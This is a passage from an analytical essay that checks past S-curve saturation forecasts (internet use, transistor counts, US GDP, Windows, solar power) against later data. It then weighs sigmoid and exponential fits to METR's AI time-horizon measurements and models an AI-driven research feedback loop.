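| US internet use has reached its ceiling, 72% of the population | 94.7% in 2024 |
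| EU internet use will not rise much above 67% | 90.2% in 2023 |
| Internet use elsewhere will rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | about 74% in 2026 |
| Transistors per processor will grow less than eightfold, levelling off by the late 2020s | about 73-fold growth by 2026 |
| US economic growth will slow steadily from 2013 | 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the twelve years before |
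| New versions of Windows will stop by the late 2020s | undecided, but Windows 10 was the newest version for longer than any before it |

### Internet use

The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States*, which uses data from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), shows why 72% looked like a ceiling. American use reached 75% in 2007, stayed between about 70% and 75% until 2015, and jumped to 86% in 2016. Pew Research Center's yearly surveys of adults show no such jump, so the source of the ITU figures probably changed its method. Pew found that use rose from 74% in 2008 to 83% in 2012 and 97% in 2026, so much of the plateau was probably a fault in the data.

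Pew did find that growth slowed briefly around 2008, partly because few young people were left to join and most older people had not yet started. That year, 89% of adults under 30 were online, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026, 89% of adults aged 65 and over were online too.

Modis's ceiling of 72% would have been a decent forecast for home broadband, which rose from 1% of American adults in 2000 to 70% in 2013, but only to 78% by 2026. Many people went online by phone instead. *New NTIA Data Show 13 Million More Internet Users in the U.S* (Goldberg, 2024) reports that a quarter of Hispanic Americans relied on a smartphone alone. In the same government survey, 83% of people aged three and over used the internet in 2023, which is lower than the other measures but still 11 points above Modis's ceiling.

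The logistic curve was a good choice for internet use, but Modis mistook the level at which growth paused for the ceiling. Internet use is a share of the population, so a forecaster could have set the ceiling at 100%, as Fisher and Pry did for market shares. A logistic curve with that ceiling, fitted to Pew's figures for 2000 and 2005 (52% and 68%), gives 85% for 2012 and 97% for 2026. Pew found 83% and 97% in those years.

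Internet use in the European Union had already passed 67% in 2010, two years before Modis's chapter appeared, and it rose every year after that, according to the World Bank's *Internet users for the European Union*. Modis also expected Europeans to end up using the internet somewhat less than Americans, remarking that they owned fewer cars and had never gone to the moon. He has been right about the difference so far, as European use was about three percentage points lower in 2023.

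His forecast for the rest of the world was the furthest off. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's population is online, which implies about 74% of people outside the United States and the EU. China had reached 70% and India nearly half by 2020, according to CFR Education's *The Internet by the Numbers*. Even Africa was at 36% in ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025).

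Modis expected internet use in poorer countries to grow a great deal eventually, but he thought they first needed infrastructure, education and higher living standards. He allowed about a decade of slow growth before the next S-curve. Mobile networks shortened the wait because a phone mast can connect a village without a cable to every house. By 2026, 97% of the world's people lived within range of at least a 3G network.

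### Transistors and the end of Moore's law

Modis derived his transistor limit from Moore's expectation of three more chip generations. The newest processor on his graph was Intel's Poulson, a 2012 server chip with 3.1 billion transistors, so eightfold growth over those three generations would have produced about 25 billion. Nvidia's Vera, a server processor announced in January 2026, has 227 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Dominate The AI Markets With Its Rubin Platform*. The transistor count therefore doubled about every 2.1 years, almost exactly the pace Moore predicted in 1975.

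Some of the growth came from using more silicon. NVIDIA's Rubin processor for AI has 336 billion transistors, about 108 times as many as Poulson, on two pieces of silicon that are each as large as the chipmaking equipment can print. Rubin has roughly three times as much silicon as Poulson and 34 times the density, so density doubled about every 2.6 years. The comparison is rough because the chips are of different kinds, but it suggests that density growth has slowed without coming close to a ceiling.

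The transistor count kept rising because both the chips and their market changed. AI companies were willing to pay for processors much larger than those in personal computers. Engineers also fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking every dimension, first by standing the transistor's current-carrying part upright and later by stacking it in layers. Intel plans to mass-produce a denser generation of chips in 2028, according to *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026). *IBM creates world's first sub-1nm computer chip* (Greene, 2026) describes an IBM chip with 100 billion transistors in an area the size of a fingernail.

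Growth could still stop by the late 2020s, but that would not show that the fit had predicted the date, because Modis had imposed it on his curve. The level is also already about nine times the curve's maximum.

Others also predicted the end of Moore's law too early. Kurzweil put it in 2019 because he expected transistor parts to be only a few atoms wide by then. Moore expected it around 2015. According to Modis, Moore expected five more generations in 1995, and later he still expected three. Modis calls these forecasts consistent, but at two years per generation the five would have run out in 2005. Moore's law arguably did end in the 2010s if it is defined strictly as a doubling of density every two years, but forecasts that the number of transistors would level off were wrong.

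In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objects that transistor counts are the wrong measure and that software also improves. He cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. This example is unusually favourable, but it shows that computers could become more capable even if transistor counts stopped growing.

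### The American economy

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to inflation-adjusted US GDP. The chi-square was 3250 for the exponential and 1112 for the logistic. He called the logistic fit three times better and concluded that the economy was near the midpoint of an S-curve.

But Modis's graph starts in the 1920s, so he had only about 80 yearly figures, and a good fit would have a chi-square of about 80. The logistic curve's chi-square is about 14 times as high. Either his error bars were far too small or neither curve describes the American economy. The comparison supports his claim that growth has not kept a constant percentage rate, since the economy grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than it has since 2000, but it provides very little evidence about a ceiling.

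Suppose the US economy followed a logistic curve with its midpoint in 2013 and was growing by 2% a year at that point. By 2024, growth would have slowed to about 1.6% a year, and the economy would have been 22% larger than in 2013. Official figures show that it was about 31% larger and grew by 2.8% in 2024.

The error was probably due in part to timing, because Modis's data ended soon after the recession of 2008 and 2009, the deepest since the 1930s. A slump at the end of a series pulls the fitted curve down and can look like the start of saturation. Kurzweil replied that GDP has nothing to do with his thesis, although his 2005 book includes a graph showing exponential growth in GDP.

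### Windows

For Windows, Modis used his rule that life cycles get shorter as a technology nears its ceiling. Windows XP was the newest version for the longest time, from 2001 to 2007. Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if its successor came out in 2012, which it did. From this, he put Windows at between 69% and 80% of its ceiling and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s.

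Windows 10 then remained the newest version for more than six years, from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP had. Under Modis's rule, the midpoint would move from XP to Windows 10, and the end would come much later.

The intervals between Windows versions depended more on Microsoft's decisions and problems than on how much room for improvement was left. XP lasted so long partly because Microsoft had to restart much of its work on Vista. Windows 10 lasted because the company had begun adding features through regular updates instead of selling a new version every few years. Microsoft could stop using new version numbers and keep changing the software. Modis also writes that life cycles become longer as an industry matures, so either a long or a short interval could count as a sign of maturity.

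### Kurzweil's exponential forecasts

Forecasters who expect growth to continue have made large errors too. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that with each two-year doubling of transistors, the circuits "also run twice as fast". Desktop processors then ran at about 1.5 gigahertz, or 1.5 billion steps per second. Doubling every two years would have brought them to about 8,700 gigahertz by January 2026, but the fastest run at about 6 gigahertz.

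Faster chips overheated, because a chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, each new generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, which offset the effect of the higher speed. By about 2005 engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. Forecasters could have seen signs of this limit in the physics of transistors, but not in the clock speeds recorded up to 2001.

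Kurzweil's preferred measure, computing power per dollar, has done much better. In his reply to Modis, he wrote that its growth was speeding up. By his own later count, it doubled about every 17 months between 2005 and 2024, which is slower than he expected but still exponential.

His broadest claim is that the rate of technical progress as a whole doubles every decade. He expected a century of progress in 25 years, and those years have now passed. By his reckoning, they should have brought four times as much technical change as the whole twentieth century.

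Technical progress has no agreed unit, but broad measures suggest that this did not happen. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years in the twentieth century and by about two since. Output per person grew roughly sixfold in that century and by a little under 40% between 2000 and 2024. Both measures have faults, since life expectancy may be approaching a limit and GDP misses many free digital services. Computing and AI have changed far faster than the rest of the economy, but Kurzweil's claim was about technology in general.

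### Solar power

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares solar projections from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with the capacity later installed. The agency repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing. By the agency's counts, the world added about 50 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023.

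The agency calls its projections scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario usually included only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so projected support for solar power weakened whenever a subsidy was due to expire. It also gave too little weight to a feedback loop in which growing production lowered panel prices and lower prices attracted more buyers, until many no longer needed a subsidy. A reader who took the scenario as a forecast would have wrongly concluded that the market was limiting solar growth, when the limit came from current policy.

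The essay finds the same error in UN projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN kept expecting the decline to level off, but the decline continued. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so the decline has to end, but we can't predict when from that limit alone.

### How early the saturation calls came

Most of these forecasts predicted saturation too early, often by a decade or more. Several followed a temporary slowdown, such as the lull in American internet use or the recession. Others relied on a limit specific to one product or policy, which people later found a way around.

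For trends that nobody understands well, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under the distribution the essay assumes, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Moore's law was 47 years old in 2012, so by this rule it had a 75% chance of reaching 2028. Processor speeds had been rising for about 30 years in 2001, so they had an 88% chance of rising for another four. They stopped rising within those four years, an outcome the rule implies in about one such case in eight.

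Knowledge of the process behind a trend should override Lindy's law. In 2005 American internet use had been growing quickly for about ten years, so the law gave even odds of at least ten more. But 68% of Americans were already online, and that share was rising by five percentage points a year, a pace that would have brought everyone online in less than seven years. The law also assumes that the forecaster observes the trend at a random moment. Critics are more likely to announce saturation when growth has just slowed, and a slowdown is some evidence that growth will soon end, even if it misled forecasters in several of these cases.

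The sample is too small and selective to show how often saturation forecasts fail. Modis's six forecasts come from one author, and three of them are about the internet. The predicted ends of Moore's law all concern one industry. The essay's examples were selected for a "Hall Of Fame" of mistakes, and a correct forecast that some product would stop growing rarely attracts attention. Modis's forecast for AIDS deaths, which came close, should also be counted.

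Checking forecasts while a trend is still running also makes predictions of saturation look worse, because researchers can reject a predicted ceiling as soon as the trend passes it but need years of flat data to be sure that one was real. A fairer test would start with a large set of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out. For each one, researchers would fit both a logistic curve and an exponential to the early data, then compare the forecasts with what followed.

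## S-curve fits to AI progress since 2025

In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to the best-known measurements of AI ability, made by the nonprofit METR, and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. METR itself had fitted an exponential. Nine months of newer results provide a small test of the two forecasts and show which did better.

### METR's time horizons

METR tests AI models on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks, and measures a task's length by how long the professionals typically take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

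METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. Let p be a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The first step assumes that

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

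In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date and fits a straight line to the record-setting models. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The first step uses a logistic curve, but that curve describes how success depends on task length and involves no assumption about progress over time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model could replace an employee for two hours, because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a job, and the tasks are much tidier than most real work.

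In March 2025 METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that they had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023 and every 2.9 months since 2024. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to horizons over time because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without slowing in the data the ceiling could be almost anywhere.

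### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

This is the ordinary logistic curve, where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ is the steepness and δ₂ is a constant. In the best fit, the inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR's scores on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fitted ceiling is about three and a half hours.

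The sigmoid typically misses the 15 scores by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no influence on the fit, because their horizons were so short. METR gave the first version of GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A sigmoid with this inflection point that also passes near the November 2025 score gives GPT-4 only a few seconds, which is too low by a factor of more than ten but counts as an error of just over 5 minutes.

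The recent scores therefore determine the fit. Measured in minutes, they lie close to a straight line, which the middle of a logistic curve can match. But the horizon also grew quickly in percentage terms, from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, doubling about every five and a half months.

The inflection date also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve bends downwards along its whole length, so it has no inflection point. The June 2025 inflection is where growth measured in minutes peaks on the fitted curve, and percentage growth would have been slowing long before then.

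### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, to explain why AI might level off. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step before they answer. The second model treats this as a separate technology:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve from 0 to 1, and reasoning ability counts only for models that reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. On the seven-month doubling trend, the horizon would have been about 6 hours by June 2026, so the ceiling would be at most around 12 hours.

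This model is Kurzweil's succession of S-curves without a third curve after the second, so progress stops unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The model can't be used to predict whether one is coming, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

They also prove that the product of several sigmoids grows roughly exponentially and then levels off. The proof uses a simplified version in which all the sigmoids start out growing at the same percentage rate and stop contributing one by one, so the product's percentage growth can only fall. METR's doubling times had shortened, so the theorem doesn't describe progress from 2019 to 2025, although the fitted model can speed up when reasoning arrives.

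Ge and colleagues were cautious about their forecasts. They called continued exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint", acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and wrote that data alone can't rule out either growth or a plateau. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In its abstract, they still describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call for better ways to evaluate them.

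### What later models scored

The table compares METR's estimates with rough reconstructions of two forecasts. Both start from the score of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit.

| Release | Model | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Exponential, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 hours | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.9 | 2.9 |
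| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| By November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | 3.5 | 10.5 |

In December 2025, before the sigmoid paper appeared, METR published a first estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon, at nearly five hours. That estimate alone didn't refute the fit, because its uncertainty range extended below three hours. Opus 4.6 was harder to reconcile with the fit, since *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the sigmoid's ceiling.

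Part of the difference comes from METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's score by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about five and a half hours, near the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The 27-hour figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses another set of new and harder tasks. That figure is about five times the adjusted ceiling and more than twice the ceiling of the model with separate base and reasoning abilities. The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, between METR's January estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024.

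The seven-month exponential was also too low, but by much less. Cotra's forecasts illustrate how hard it is to judge a trend from one new result. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. After Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative, but METR's November figure is close to her original median, allowing for the change of tasks.

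Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to have produced the growth in METR's time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of testers and tasks that no tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would change them all by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger testers on harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

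### Four curves that fit equally well

The later scores refute the June 2025 inflection point and its ceiling, but not the claim that AI progress could level off soon. A reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows that the scores up to GPT-5.2 are of little use for predicting future progress. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. METR's calculation treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, whereas the reanalysis assumes that difficulty rises with length but lets it vary among tasks of the same length.

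The reanalysis then fits four curves to ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve and a power law allow faster-than-exponential growth, and a saturating curve puts a ceiling on ability. All four fit the data about equally well. The table shows when the horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% ranges in brackets.

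| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

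Choosing between these curves therefore requires grounds other than the fit. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the initial range of possible dates. METR's measurements provide no more support for a singularity at a particular date than for a particular ceiling.

The fits provide some evidence about the recent past. The power law could have shown growth slower or faster than exponential, and it showed faster growth. A METR researcher replied that the curved models would probably fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. When the reanalysis included the older AI models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none fitted well around a visible bend in mid-2024.

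### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined that bend with a better test than comparing fits. It used four data series: METR's time horizons and three indexes built from other tests. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each series, checked how well they predicted results up to six months later, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

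Three of the four series showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. METR's series uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there represents exponential growth. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

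This supports Ge and colleagues on one point, since they also credit reasoning for the recent gains. They expected those gains to run out around mid-2026, whereas a steeper straight line implies no end date. Epoch AI's test can't distinguish between these expectations, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Two of them could have bent towards slower growth, so the test could have detected a slowdown, but it wasn't designed to look for a plateau.

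The fourth series, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not trained them for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

The three accelerating series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers improve models in these fields through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This method works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse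 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference may be larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that test results imply a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

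Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is probably too high. He derived it from Epoch AI's general index of ability, and METR's November update found about the same time horizon at a success rate of only 50%. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter. A METR researcher puts Opus 4.5's at 42 minutes, about a seventh of its 50% horizon. A similar ratio would reduce 27 hours to roughly four, which is still about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. That gap matters to a forecast of transformed lives, which depends on what AI can do outside tests. But four months of slower growth is weak evidence of a ceiling.

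### Tests with a maximum score

Many graphs of AI progress level off because no model can score more than 100% on a test. This limit turns steady exponential progress into an S-curve. In METR's formula, the ratio of successes to failures on tasks of length t is (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon. If h grows exponentially, so does this ratio, which means the success rate follows a logistic curve over time.

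The next table assumes a test made up of one-hour tasks, a β of 1 and a horizon that doubles every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 12 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 16 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 94% |

After month 12 the score gains fewer and fewer points because it is nearing the test's maximum, although the model is still improving at the same rate. A critic who wants to infer from such a curve that AI progress is ending has to show that scores on harder tests are levelling off too.

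Time horizons have no maximum, which is partly why METR uses them, but METR can still run out of hard tasks. Its January set had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR estimated the human time for 26 of those 31 instead of measuring it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range of the set, so METR has to extrapolate and the estimate becomes very uncertain. This is why the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

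As models improve, their percentage scores flatten near the maximum, which can look like saturation. Estimates of their time horizons also become very uncertain, so a real slowdown could go unnoticed for months. METR's new tasks reduced this uncertainty, but paying people to do tasks of matching length becomes more expensive as horizons grow.

### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the sigmoid paper first in his list of mistaken saturation forecasts. He accepts that AI progress must level off eventually. But he thinks anyone who expects that to happen before AI reaches some dangerous level should either explain what will stop progress or default to Lindy's law.

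Under the law, a trend that is t years old has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. This assumes that an observer comes across the trend at a random moment, so the share of its total length T that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if that share is at most t/(t + s), which has probability t/(t + s).

Alexander dates the current period of AI scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more is 50%. Alexander says the trend would last seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

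The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander also mentions 2017, the year he gives for GPT-1. Someone who thinks reasoning models started a new trend would count from September 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of 2 more years | 5 more years | 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 82% | 64% | 47% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 46% | 25% | 15% |

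The rule doesn't specify which row to use. Starting in 2019 assumes that the faster growth since 2024 belongs to the same trend. If a trend means a constant doubling time, the seven-month trend has already ended because growth sped up. The 22% is the chance of any change of shape, so the chance of saturation alone should be lower.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people began to argue about the end of AI progress when AI became important and expensive, and a trend is more likely to be near its limits at such a time than at a random one. But METR's data showed no slowing when Alexander wrote, which is some evidence against an early end.

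Even taken at face value, the rule supports endless growth less than the essay's title suggests. It gives the trend a 59% chance of ending within ten years. It contradicts confident forecasts that AI will level off this year, but it also gives growth only about a 27% chance of continuing until 2045.

### Limits on money, chips, power and data

Some causes of AI progress are well known, so forecasters don't have to rely on Lindy's law. Companies spend more money on more chips, which use more electricity, and train models on more data. Each of these has limits that forecasters can estimate without fitting a curve to AI's abilities.

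Money has the clearest limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing grew a little more than fourfold a year from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, when it reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. World output is about $120 trillion a year. At the same growth rate, Anthropic would spend 1% of world output on computing by about the end of 2028, and all of it by early 2032. This growth must therefore slow within about five years, and probably much sooner. Lindy's law alone would give a seven-year-old trend a 58% chance of lasting another five years.

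A limit on spending would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, a company can buy 1.7 times as much computing each year on a constant budget, or about seven times as much if its budget quadruples annually. If time horizons depended only on the amount of computing, holding the budget constant would lengthen their doubling time from 3.6 months to about 14. Growth would still be exponential, with no apparent ceiling. Better algorithms would speed it up, although researchers would also have less new computing power for the experiments that produce them.

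Chip factories and large power stations take years to build, so forecasters can count the ones under construction and estimate the most chips and power that AI companies could use over the next few years. The estimate is less useful further ahead, because high prices encourage companies to build more. It can also be too low in the short run if AI companies outbid other buyers of chips and electricity.

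Growth in reinforcement learning may also be limited. If it uses 4% of training compute and its share grows fivefold a year, it will use all training compute after two years and can then grow only as fast as the total. If its growing share caused the recent acceleration in AI progress, progress should then return to the older, slower trend. In early 2026 it was reasonable to expect this slowdown to begin in 2026 or 2027, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months does not yet show it.

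The supply of data looked like a firm limit when developers trained models mainly on human-written text, which is limited. Reinforcement learning partly got around this, since a model can produce its own attempts at a problem and a computer can check them. The limit still applies where no computer can check the result, which would help explain why models are much better at programming than at designing evaluations. This suggests that progress could level off in some kinds of work and continue in others.

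The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines such inputs in an explicit model to forecast when an AI system will be able to replace a company's entire research staff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with research. Previously, the group member with the earliest forecast gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

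The size of this revision shows that a model with named causes can also be badly wrong, but critics can see which input changed. They could accept the rest of the model and dispute METR's estimate of the speed-up, which METR puts at 1.3 to 3 times. With the sigmoid fit, they could only dispute the shape of the curve, because γ doesn't represent any particular shortage.

An argument based on a named limit is also easier to test early. Forecasters can follow budgets, chip orders and power contracts while AI is still improving quickly, and revise the predicted date if a company finds more money or needs fewer chips. They can also predict what should happen at the limit, such as a longer doubling time when spending stops growing. They can't check a fitted ceiling until growth slows or passes it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed the ceiling fitted by Ge and colleagues in the same month that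 they published it.

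## Whether the objection applies to AI that improves itself

The exponential and logistic curves fitted to METR's time horizons both describe progress led by human researchers. Good and Vinge expected an intelligence explosion to come from a feedback loop in which AI does the research and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. The S-curve objection is to the claim that past trends will continue. The feedback loop could be strong even if every past trend in computing had levelled off, because AI would be doing the research instead of humans.

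### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well as to the whole economy. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the current research effort. Then

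growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If hiring stopped, growth would slow because A^(−β) keeps shrinking, and someone fitting curves to the data might report a ceiling even though the equation has none.

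Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

The returns parameter r = λ/β expresses the same condition in one number, with 1 as the dividing line. r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, or twice as much when r is 1.

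Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The time to the next doubling depends on how many more papers that doubling requires.

| Doubling | Papers needed triple each time (r = 0.63) | Papers needed double (r = 1) | Papers needed rise by half (r = 1.7) |
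|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 6.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 10.1 | 2 | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. In the last column, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

In the slowing column, each doubling takes longer than the last but another always follows, so the growth is not an S-curve. Growth can also be fast for a while before it slows. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month and each later one took 35% longer than the one before (an r of 0.7), software would still become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

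### The same loop with a ceiling

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2 and λ − β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times as large, take only 3.3 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, all ten take about 20 months, and the tenth takes about eight days.

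Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/M), the damping term from the logistic equation, adds a ceiling M. In the table below, the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level. In the last column, β includes the extra difficulty near the ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Months since the start | Growth rate (start = 1) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 14.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
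| 10% | 18.6 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 19.8 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 21.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 21.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Software reaches half the ceiling after 20.1 months, compared with 19.6 months if there were no ceiling, so the ceiling hardly delays growth up to that point, though it eventually stops it. The result is an S-curve, because r falls as software approaches the ceiling. Percentage growth peaks a third of the way up, where r drops below 1.

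AI progress could therefore follow an S-curve and still include an intelligence explosion. To rule out an explosion, a critic needs evidence that r will already be below 1 when AI takes over the research, or that the ceiling is only slightly above the level AI has reached by then.

### Chalmers on ever smaller gains

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this kind of objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued in 2010 that human-level AI would lead to far more intelligent AI. McDermott pointed out that if each generation's gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, the total approaches a limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1.

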